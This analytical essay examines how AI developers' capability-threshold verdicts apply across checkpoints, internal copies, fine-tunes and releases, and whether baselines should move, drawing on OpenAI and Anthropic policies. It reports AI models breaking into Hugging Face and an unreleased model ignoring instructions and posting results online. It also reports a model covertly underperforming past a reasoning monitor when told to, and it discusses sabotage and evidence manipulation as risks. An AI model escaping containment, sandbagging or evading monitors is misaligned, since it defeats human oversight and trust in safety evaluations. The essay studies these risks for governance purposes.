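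The same argument weakens the case for caution about publishing weights. In the decision example, suppose another company publishes an equally dangerous model two months after someone finds the missed capability. If the developer counts only the damage its own model adds, the loss from publishing falls from $600 million to $40 million, and releasing now becomes the better choice. But the other company can reason the same way. OpenAI warns in its gpt-oss study that a series of open releases could reach High or Critical even if no single release is a clear step up, and recommends considering the total risk as well as what each model adds.

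A few months can also be valuable because software companies can use a strong hosted model to find and fix flaws before attackers have an open equivalent. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time. Withdrawing a model would take it away from defenders too, but restricting it to vetted users avoids most of that loss. Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke in.

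All these estimates measure the age of the closed models that open models can match today, but the value of withdrawing a model depends on how long open models will take to match that one. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that AISI had ever recorded. On AISI's short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February, before those jumps. A developer deciding in June whether to withdraw one of the April models could not have assumed that attackers would have an equivalent by August.

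## Which version of a model a verdict covers

Before withdrawing or restricting a model, a developer has to work out which versions share the problem. One name may cover many training checkpoints (saved copies of the parameters), an internal testing copy that doesn't refuse requests, the released model and its later updates. The developer may also have made smaller models from it. These versions differ in what they can do and who has access to them.

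Further training changes M, while new tools or wider access change the methods e that people can use. A verdict of "under" carries over to a new version M′ only if P(M′, e) is still below T for every method its users will have. Developers can't rerun every test after every change, so they need rules for when to assume that the verdict still holds.

Under the timeless standard, if someone fine-tunes a model M into a dangerous version M′, then M was over the threshold all along, because fine-tuning is a method of getting the dangerous capability out of M. Under the time-indexed standard, M can be under the threshold while M′ is over it. Separate verdicts are more useful to a company with both versions on its servers, but the company has to assess each new version again.

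### Training and internal use

During training, a model's abilities can grow from one checkpoint to the next while only the developer's staff can use it. If the model has tools during training, it can also act on its own.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model with High capability needs security controls during development, but most safeguards against misuse aren't required until release. If the High capability is in cybersecurity, the model also needs safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers didn't intend, before large-scale internal use. Models that have reached Critical capability, or that OpenAI forecasts will reach it, need safeguards during development "irrespective of deployment plans".

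Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that the models that broke into Hugging Face in July were a more capable unreleased model and copies of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails. A day before reporting this, OpenAI disclosed that another unreleased model had ignored instructions to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them publicly.

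OpenAI later tested the safeguards that customers' models had at the time and believes they would have prevented the break-in. If so, a release verdict on Sol that relied on those safeguards gave no assurance about the copy without them. OpenAI had also concentrated its monitoring on the internal uses it considered riskiest, and did not monitor every training run or task in which a model used tools. Under the system it described in August, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something concerning. Staff are then expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A model could therefore keep working for about an hour after the first detection.

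Staff can be a danger too. Transformer points out that many researchers work with helpful-only models, so a malicious employee may not need a jailbreak. A model that writes code for its successors could also sabotage experiments in ways that are hard to notice, even if no human wants it to.

OpenAI has since divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says a model must pass a safety review before it advances to the next stage. OpenAI also thinks frontier models should train without live internet access for now, because it can't yet rely on their alignment. A review at each stage makes clearer which version and kind of access a verdict covers.

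Anthropic's regular Risk Reports include an internal model only if the company has determined that the model could pose significantly greater risks related to high-stakes misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier report. A model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies. Between reports, Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds than any model it has publicly analysed.

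The 30 days start when Anthropic makes its finding, and it has no deadline for making one. If staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes its finding on 1 May, it can publish on 31 May, after three months of use, and still follow the rule. The rule also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which count when Anthropic releases a model publicly. Leaving them out makes sense as long as only trusted employees have access, but a thief who stole the weights would get the same help with a weapon whether or not Anthropic had released the model.

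### Release, updates and retirement

Release lets many more people try to elicit dangerous abilities, but they may not all get the same version. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI would first give GPT-6 Astra to a small group including the US government and companies in its trusted access program for cybersecurity. Defenders would later get more access through the Daybreak Blue program. The cybersecurity scores in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* come from a version with Daybreak Blue access, not the one ordinary customers use. A verdict based on those scores covers what the most trusted users can do, and what others could do if they got past the restrictions.

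Refusals also make it harder to know which version a score describes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports four biology tests on a model trained to refuse some of the questions. It also gives a conservative upper bound, calculated by counting every refusal as a correct answer.

| Biology test | Score that suggests High | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
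| Troubleshooting virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting errors in published protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting errors in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

On the third test, the model as trained scores below the line, but its adjusted score is above it. A helpful-only version would probably score between the two, since it would get some of the refused questions wrong. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, and said further laboratory studies might change that classification.

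A developer may change a model after release without changing its name. OpenAI warns that its comparisons of Astra with older models may use scores from later versions of those models, which may differ from the scores it published at launch. A score can also change while the model stays the same, as when OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a set of health tests on 22 September because it had set up the tests wrongly. A reader comparing two scores for "the same model" needs to know whether the model changed or the score was corrected.

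Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reassesses a model when a new or updated deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a threshold whose risks the company hasn't already addressed. One example is a "significant change in the deployment conditions of an existing model", such as a major new feature, that makes the old report no longer reasonably applicable, so a model may need reassessment even if its weights stay the same. OpenAI uses Astra to run always-on agents called "dots", and it added an appendix about them to Astra's system card on 29 September. OpenAI had already warned in the card that longer runs and different scaffolds could elicit behaviour that the original tests missed, which makes always-on agents an obvious case for reassessment.

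A developer can release one version of a model and withhold the next, even when the version number changes only slightly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September but held back GPT-6.1 Astra, explaining that it sometimes needs more time to meet its safety standards. The first model's approval evidently didn't carry over to the second.

Retirement stops customers from using a hosted model, but the developer may keep the weights. Anthropic's Risk Reports will normally no longer cover a model that the company has withdrawn and stopped using. Nobody then has to check whether new scaffolds have made the stored copy dangerous. This matters little while newer models are more capable and equally well protected, because a thief would rather steal those, but it matters more if the company moves old weights to less secure storage.

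### When small changes add up

Developers make many derivative models by fine-tuning a model for one purpose, distilling it into a smaller model, or quantizing it (storing its parameters at lower precision to make it cheaper to run). If the original model was below High, OpenAI presumes that these derivatives "will ordinarily not require additional safety measures", unless there is reason to believe that capability has increased significantly.

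This is sensible for quantized models. Storing the parameters less precisely usually makes a model slightly less capable, and fully testing each copy would take staff away from riskier models. Distilled models are also usually weaker than the model they learn from, though a developer may add new training data during distillation.

Extending a verdict to fine-tuned models is harder to justify. OpenAI may not have to fine-tune a hosted model when testing it, so it could find the model below High without fine-tuning it and then presume that fine-tuned derivatives are below High too. The original tests may have provided little evidence for that presumption.

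If the testers did fine-tune the model, how far the presumption extends depends on their budget. Suppose they spent $1 million trying to make the model dangerous and failed. An ordinary fine-tune costing $100,000 is then unlikely to make it dangerous by accident. But later fine-tunes can build on that one. After ten rounds in the same direction, each costing $100,000, the model has had as much training as the testers gave it, and the original test is little help in judging further rounds.

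Many small changes can together take a model over a threshold even if each is exempt. In this invented example, the threshold is 50%, and the developer counts a gain of at least 5 percentage points as significant. Each version is a fine-tune of the one before.

| Version | Actual score | Developer compares with the previous version | Developer compares with the last version it tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
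| Original | 35% | Tested | Tested |
| First update | 39% | Exempt | Exempt |
| Second update | 43% | Exempt | Tested, under |
| Third update | 47% | Exempt | Exempt |
| Fourth update | 51% | Exempt | Tested, over |

If the developer compares each version with the one before, it never finds a significant gain and never tests the model again. If it compares each version with the last one it tested, the gains add up and it tests again at the fourth update. OpenAI's wording favors the second method, because the exemption is for models made from one that OpenAI has "previously determined" to be below High. A derivative that skipped testing has no determination of its own. But someone could argue that the original determination covers every model descended from the tested one, and the framework doesn't address this.

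Comparing with the last tested version works only if that version scored far enough below the threshold T. Let s be the smallest gain that counts as significant. An untested version always scores less than s above the last tested one, so it can't cross T if the last tested score was at least s below T. If the last tested score was closer to T than that, the developer has to test every update. For example, if the developer had tested the third update in the table and found 47%, it could no longer exempt an update that adds 4 points.

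Anthropic's off-cycle rule for public releases handles gradual change fairly well. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has already analysed in public, rather than with the last one it released, so a run of small releases will eventually count as significant. But a general comparison can miss a fine-tune that makes a model much better at one dangerous task and no better at anything else.

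The developer also can't know how much capability a version has gained without measuring it. Quick automated tests on every update would solve most of this problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* provides for "light touch evaluations" of this kind, which OpenAI says it may run when it releases an updated model or has reason to believe a model's risks have changed. Making them mandatory for every derivative would be a modest change.

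Gains from different sources can add up. An update, a new tool and a larger token budget might each add 6 percentage points to the original model's 35%. If a different team approves each one, nobody may notice that together they take the model to 53%.

Outsiders can also make derivatives of a hosted model by training their own model on its answers, and the developer has no control over the result. Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to protecting even its less dangerous models from this kind of distillation. Anthropic dropped that commitment in 2024, explaining that those models hadn't reached potentially harmful thresholds. That reasoning depends on the verdicts on those models being correct. If later methods show that one of them was over a threshold, outsiders may already have copied its abilities into their own models.

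### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 with AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model had crossed the relevant threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under Anthropic's 2025 burden-of-proof rule, this was enough reason to apply the safeguards, even though the company had not found that the model had crossed the threshold.

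Anthropic reached this verdict because it had not resolved its doubts about Opus 4. It did not claim to know that the model could give dangerous help, or that it could do so after further training. A precaution like this can still have lasting effects. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as robust as ASL-3 for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make such chemical or biological weapons.

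Eight days before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the danger from weapons came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that they were more likely to get one through a jailbreak than through theft. That reasoning is plausible for the released model, but the change also meant that the safeguards for Opus 4 didn't aim to stop some of the people with the best access to its unrestricted versions.

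### Two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026

The UK's AI Security Institute tested two checkpoints of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company network. The earlier checkpoint completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs, and the later one in 6 of 10. These results measure each checkpoint's present ability with the institute's methods, and they are not a verdict under Anthropic's policy.

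A 50% threshold would put the two checkpoints on opposite sides, even though they share a name. But ten runs each are too few to show that the later one was better. If both had the same ability and completed nine of the twenty runs between them, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 37% of the time.

The difference may also matter less to an attacker who can try several times. If attempts are independent, five tries at a 30% success rate give an 83% chance of at least one success, while five tries at 60% give 99%. Real attempts may alert the defenders, which would make the first few count for more. A developer that tested only the earlier checkpoint should still retest the later one, but the earlier result would already have been good reason to worry.

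### GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026

OpenAI's announcements about Astra moved from doubt to a finding of present ability in less than a month.

| Date | OpenAI's position | What it paused or restarted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 August | Cannot rule out Critical | Paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Astra may be Critical | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models for release; its largest planned run was still on hold |
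| 28 August | No new verdict | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Astra is Critical | Still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Safeguards are sufficient for release | Began the release |

On 7 August OpenAI had only preliminary results and expert assessments, but by 1 September it had much more direct evidence. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that asks models to exploit known software flaws. The model might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones. While taking that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account. The Critical definition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, so OpenAI still had to use some judgment.

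What OpenAI held back included larger training runs for future versions of Astra. Nobody could test those versions because they didn't exist yet, so holding back the runs concerned their expected ability.

The verdict on Astra did not cause all the delays. The two-week pause followed the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra played no part. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune that the release was some weeks late because everything had stopped after that incident and the company then took extra time to check its safeguards. Some training on Astra continued in August under stricter controls, so the version OpenAI judged Critical may have differed from the one that raised the doubt. OpenAI hasn't published results showing how much of the new verdict came from further training rather than further testing.

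OpenAI set new requirements and then restarted the large run, four days before it announced the verdict. This seems consistent with its rule that development of a Critical model must halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards. But the 2025 framework contains no detailed Critical standard that outsiders could compare with those requirements. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached Critical, but it apparently hadn't finished rewriting it when Astra reached that level.

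Astra also shows that some doubts can remain after the final verdict. OpenAI found it below High in AI self-improvement, but that conclusion could be wrong if the model hid its ability. When OpenAI told Astra to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of its deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform covertly. Astra underperformed covertly only when told to, and it didn't try to hide anything when OpenAI merely mentioned the monitoring. This makes hidden ability less likely but doesn't rule it out.

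### What the law requires

The European Union's rules on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its main training run, and it remains the same model if the same developer modifies it afterwards. A developer therefore can't avoid its duties for a model by fine-tuning it and calling the result a derivative.

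Developers can show that they comply by signing the EU's code of practice, as OpenAI has. Signatories agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, with lighter tests at chosen points and fuller assessments when needed. OpenAI commits to updating its report on a model if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its basis for accepting the risk "has been materially undermined". The code gives more examples of such grounds than OpenAI does, including new tools, more computation per task, and advances in testing methods. An outsider's new scaffold could count as an advance in testing methods even if the developer had changed nothing. If a developer's deliberate change to a model requires an updated report, the developer must finish the new assessment before putting the changed model on the market.

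Outside companies that modify a model have fewer duties. The Commission's guidelines generally treat such a company as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1%, so very few of these companies will count as providers. Small changes can also add up. If two companies modify a model in turn, each using 20% of the original computation, the result has had 40% more training, although neither company has reached a third. The original developer's duties continue, but it may not know what others have done with weights it has published.

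California's SB 53 (the Transparency in Frontier AI Act) took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it counts later fine-tuning towards that total. These developers must publish a report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The largest developers must also explain how they decide that a modification is substantial. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company uses to comply with the act, gives examples of material changes but no measurable cutoff.

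SB 53 also requires large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risks from using a model internally, including the risk that it gets around human oversight, and to send summaries of their assessments to the state. OpenAI therefore applies its legal framework to some internal models, but only for the oversight risk.

A verdict under a company's own thresholds doesn't determine the company's legal obligations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* concerns harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars. The legal framework covers single incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A model could therefore fall below the High threshold and still pose a risk that OpenAI has to assess by law.

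New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version follows California's law closely, so developers in both states will probably have considerable discretion over when a modified model needs a new report.

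## Whether thresholds should move as tools and defences change

A model can become more or less dangerous even if nobody changes it or finds a better way to use it. If hospitals improve their network security, a model that could break into them last year may fail this year. If cheap automated laboratories appear, the same written advice may help a novice do much more than before.

A model can become more dangerous over time because people can elicit more from it or because the same abilities now do more harm. An ordinary retest detects only the first change, because testers usually keep the tasks the same.

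The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) describes two biology results that show the difference between capability and danger. In one study, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But in a trial with 153 participants, models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people could complete multi-stage laboratory work. The first result is a gain in capability, while the second suggests that materials and practical skill still limited the danger. Those limits could weaken without any change to the models.

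### Fixed baselines

Many thresholds compare a model with a baseline, meaning the tools and knowledge people would have without it. OpenAI ties several of its baselines to a specific year. Its High threshold for biology and chemistry uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline. A model reaches High in self-improvement if, compared with how OpenAI's researchers worked in 2024, it helps them as much as giving each one a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. It can reach Critical by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months.

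Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is similar. A model crosses it if it can replace the scarce expert, one of perhaps a few hundred in the world, whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic explains in a footnote that "otherwise" means, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

Measuring against a fixed year stops the standard from loosening as people get used to each new model. Suppose AI research doubles in speed every year from 2024. It would pass OpenAI's fivefold threshold after about 2.3 years if measured against 2024, but would never reach it if measured against the previous year, because the increase would always be twofold.

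The same thing can happen with help for novices. In an invented example, 10% of novices can complete a dangerous task with 2021 tools, and each new model raises that share by 5 percentage points. The developer counts a gain of 20 points as meaningful help.

| Tools | Success rate | Gain over the previous row | Gain over 2021 tools |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 tools | 10% | – | – |
| First model | 15% | 5 points | 5 points |
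| Second model | 20% | 5 points | 10 points |
| Third model | 25% | 5 points | 15 points |
| Fourth model | 30% | 5 points | 20 points |
| Fifth model | 35% | 5 points | 25 points |

No model in the table looks dangerous when compared with its predecessor, but the fourth reaches the threshold when compared with the fixed baseline, and the fifth is 25 percentage points above that baseline. If a thousand novices attempt the task each year, successes rise from 100 to 350, though no release adds more than 50. More frequent testing wouldn't help, because every test result in the table is already correct.

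OpenAI also uses 2021 as an example date when deciding which dangers to track. It tracks a capability only if the harm is "net new", meaning people couldn't cause it in the same way, at the same scale or for the same cost with existing tools and without frontier AI. If "existing tools" came to include last year's frontier models, a danger could drop off the list just because those models had made it common.

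However, fixed baselines are awkward to test against because nobody can give a control group the internet exactly as it was in 2021. A control group that uses today's search engines may get help from AI without asking for it, which would make the model's contribution look smaller than it is.

OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds are not tied to a particular year. They refer to "existing bottlenecks" and to "hardened" targets, and what counts as hardened will presumably change as defences improve. A model that meets one of these thresholds now could therefore fall below it later, even if OpenAI changes neither the model nor the threshold's wording.

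### The case for a moving baseline

A developer deciding whether to release a model can affect only what happens next. If the fourth model in the example is already free to download, withholding the fifth prevents about 50 successes a year, not 250. CSIS therefore wants evaluations to measure how much risk a model adds beyond that posed by the tools an actor already has.

This argument depends on who controls the earlier models. If the developer hosts the fourth model, it can add safeguards to both the fourth and the fifth and prevent the harm from either, so it shouldn't treat its own hosted models as something it can't change.

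The two baselines are related in a simple way. Let S(M, W) be an actor's success rate with model M in world W, and S(0, W) the rate without the model. Then

S(M, W_now) − S(0, W_2021) = [S(M, W_now) − S(0, W_now)] + [S(0, W_now) − S(0, W_2021)].

The left side is the gain over a fixed baseline. The first bracket is what the model adds today, and the second is how much easier the task has become without the model. For the fifth model, with the fourth already freely available, the equation becomes 25 = 5 + 20.

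A moving baseline is sometimes stricter than a fixed one. Suppose better defences cut the success rate without the model from 10% to 5%, and the rate with it to 12%. The model's gain is now only 2 percentage points over the fixed baseline, but 7 over the moving one. Attackers with the model succeed more than twice as often as attackers without it, which a developer using only the fixed baseline would miss. Publishing both brackets gives readers more information than publishing either alone, and the only extra work is testing a control group with current tools.

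AI sometimes improves defences. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, AI systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS. Hugging Face used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events from the July break-in within hours instead of days. But other defences have been delayed. The US government published a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA in 2023, and an update due in August 2025 was still unfinished a year later. A threshold should therefore move only for defences that people have put in place.

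### Time to adapt

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that society usually gets some warning of a new capability, because the most advanced developers reach it some time before it becomes cheap and widely available. She calls this interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to prepare. Indefinitely preventing a capability from spreading would require increasingly intrusive controls as it became cheaper to reproduce.

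Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why the interval exists in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). Better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of training a model to a given level of capability. This has an "access effect", because more people can afford that level, and a "performance effect", because those who were already spending can train more capable models for the same money. If costs halve every year, a model that costs $100 million today will cost $12.5 million in three years, and a company still spending $100 million will get a model that would cost $800 million today. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover dangerous capabilities first, but others soon gain them too.

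On this view, once a model crosses a threshold, defenders need to finish their preparations before the capability spreads. Open models are only months behind closed ones, which may give companies time to patch a piece of software, but not to build a vaccine factory. The date at which a threshold can safely be relaxed will therefore differ between dangers. A developer could find that date by repeating the original test against current defences, but shouldn't set it in advance.

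Adaptation time is also a reason to keep the threshold strict at first. If each model is compared only with the one before, the threshold may be crossed without anyone declaring it, and the adaptation period would then never officially start. Even a company that expects to relax its safeguards later needs a fixed baseline so that it can tell governments when to begin preparing.

### When rivals' models count

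OpenAI and Anthropic both have clauses that let them take other companies' models into account. These clauses change what the company does about a model that has crossed a capability threshold, but they don't move the threshold itself.

| | OpenAI, 2025 framework | Anthropic, 2026 policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What can change | The safeguards required for that danger | The case for continuing despite high risk |
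| When it applies | OpenAI has rigorously confirmed that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards | Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high, and argues partly from how little its own models add |
| Conditions | The change doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk; OpenAI announces it, stays more protective than the rival and shares evidence of this | Anthropic analyses its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to warn the public and encourage regulation |
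| Extra approval | None specified in the clause | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust, if the argument plays a major role |

OpenAI's conditions are fairly demanding, but its framework also has an easier route to weaker safeguards. When the Safety Advisory Group decides whether ordinary safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models that have crossed a threshold. The three conditions don't apply to that decision, so the group could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without OpenAI announcing it.

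Staying more protective than a rival may not mean much if the rival's safeguards are weak. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attempts at misuse and a rival's stop 60%. If attackers can all use the rival's model, OpenAI could argue that lowering its figure to 65% adds little risk. Other developers could say the same, and the least careful company would then set the standard for everyone. Because OpenAI promises to stay more protective, it would have to tighten its safeguards again if the rival improved. However, the clause doesn't specify what happens if the rival withdraws its model.

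Anthropic justifies its approach with the opposite worry, that careful developers will pause while careless ones carry on and set the pace. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that some of Anthropic's protections, including the ASL-3 safeguards for chemical and biological weapons, also don't depend on what rivals do.

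Competitors' safety measures can also raise Anthropic's standards. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a model able to automate AI research can make a strong case for safety, it promises to match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and to delay its own models until it does. If a competitor has introduced a single better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic promises only to make a significant effort to match it.

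### Anthropic's July 2026 revision

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has had several baselines within a year. In February 2026, Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In April it clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. The July version no longer refers to specific years. A model still crosses the threshold if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. Otherwise, Anthropic must observe or expect progress twice as fast as both the progress it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help.

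"Twice the pace" means two years' progress in one. If gains in computation and algorithms normally increase effective compute ninefold in a year, doubling the pace means an 81-fold increase in a year. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly account for much of the speedup, and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

In July Anthropic also decided that steady or slowing overall progress would not cross the threshold, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement (AI improving AI at an increasing rate), whereas in this case AI's contribution might only keep offsetting a slowdown elsewhere.

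In the invented figures below, 1 is the fastest pace Anthropic has seen without significant help from AI.

| Situation | Pace without AI | AI multiplies it by | Actual pace | Over the threshold? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only AI's contribution changes | 1 | 2 | 2 | Yes |
| Other progress slows sharply | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1 | No |
| Other progress partly recovers | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2 | Yes |

There is a good argument for the "no" in the second row. Society has as much time to adapt as before, and the actual pace is easier to measure than the pace in an imaginary world without AI. But AI contributes as much in the second row as in the third. If a chip shortage caused the slowdown, Anthropic could cross the threshold when the shortage ended, even if its models had not improved at research. Its planned safeguards, such as recording and analysing all critical AI development activity, would take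 time to build.

Anthropic can partly avoid this problem because the threshold also counts a doubling that the company expects, but it would have to foresee the recovery. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened.

Pace is also only one of the dangers. In its recommendations for this threshold, Anthropic warns that by then AI systems might do much of the research behind risk assessments and be able to manipulate the evidence. That danger depends on how much of the work AI does, so it is just as serious in the second row as in the third. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers some of it. But the commitments to outside review and to delaying development when Anthropic is in the lead depend on the automated-research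 threshold, so a steady pace could postpone those too. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with lighter requirements, and one based on AI's share of research work would fill this gap.

Progress has not been steady so far. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause.

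The baseline matters a lot because the estimate is so close to 2. If AI had already raised the pace by just 6% before October 2025, progress would now be slightly more than twice the pace without AI (1.9 × 1.06 = 2.01). Anthropic was fairly confident that the speedup in 2025 came from other causes, in which case no correction is needed. The choice of models also matters. thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at released models could still see one jump and otherwise no change in pace.

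Experts who applied the same definition disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July already had, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "not crossed" for that date. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, concluded in November that Anthropic had crossed it (*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, 2026). On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, a judgement it based on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress.

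Anthropic's July revision took effect a week before the date on which METR thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. The revision probably didn't decide the August verdict, because Anthropic's own indicators already showed progress speeding up by less than a factor of two. Outsiders can't fully check this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The policy may change again. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over the development of its most advanced models. A developer that redefines a threshold it may be about to cross could give its next verdict under both the old and new definitions, so readers can see whether the redefinition changed the verdict.
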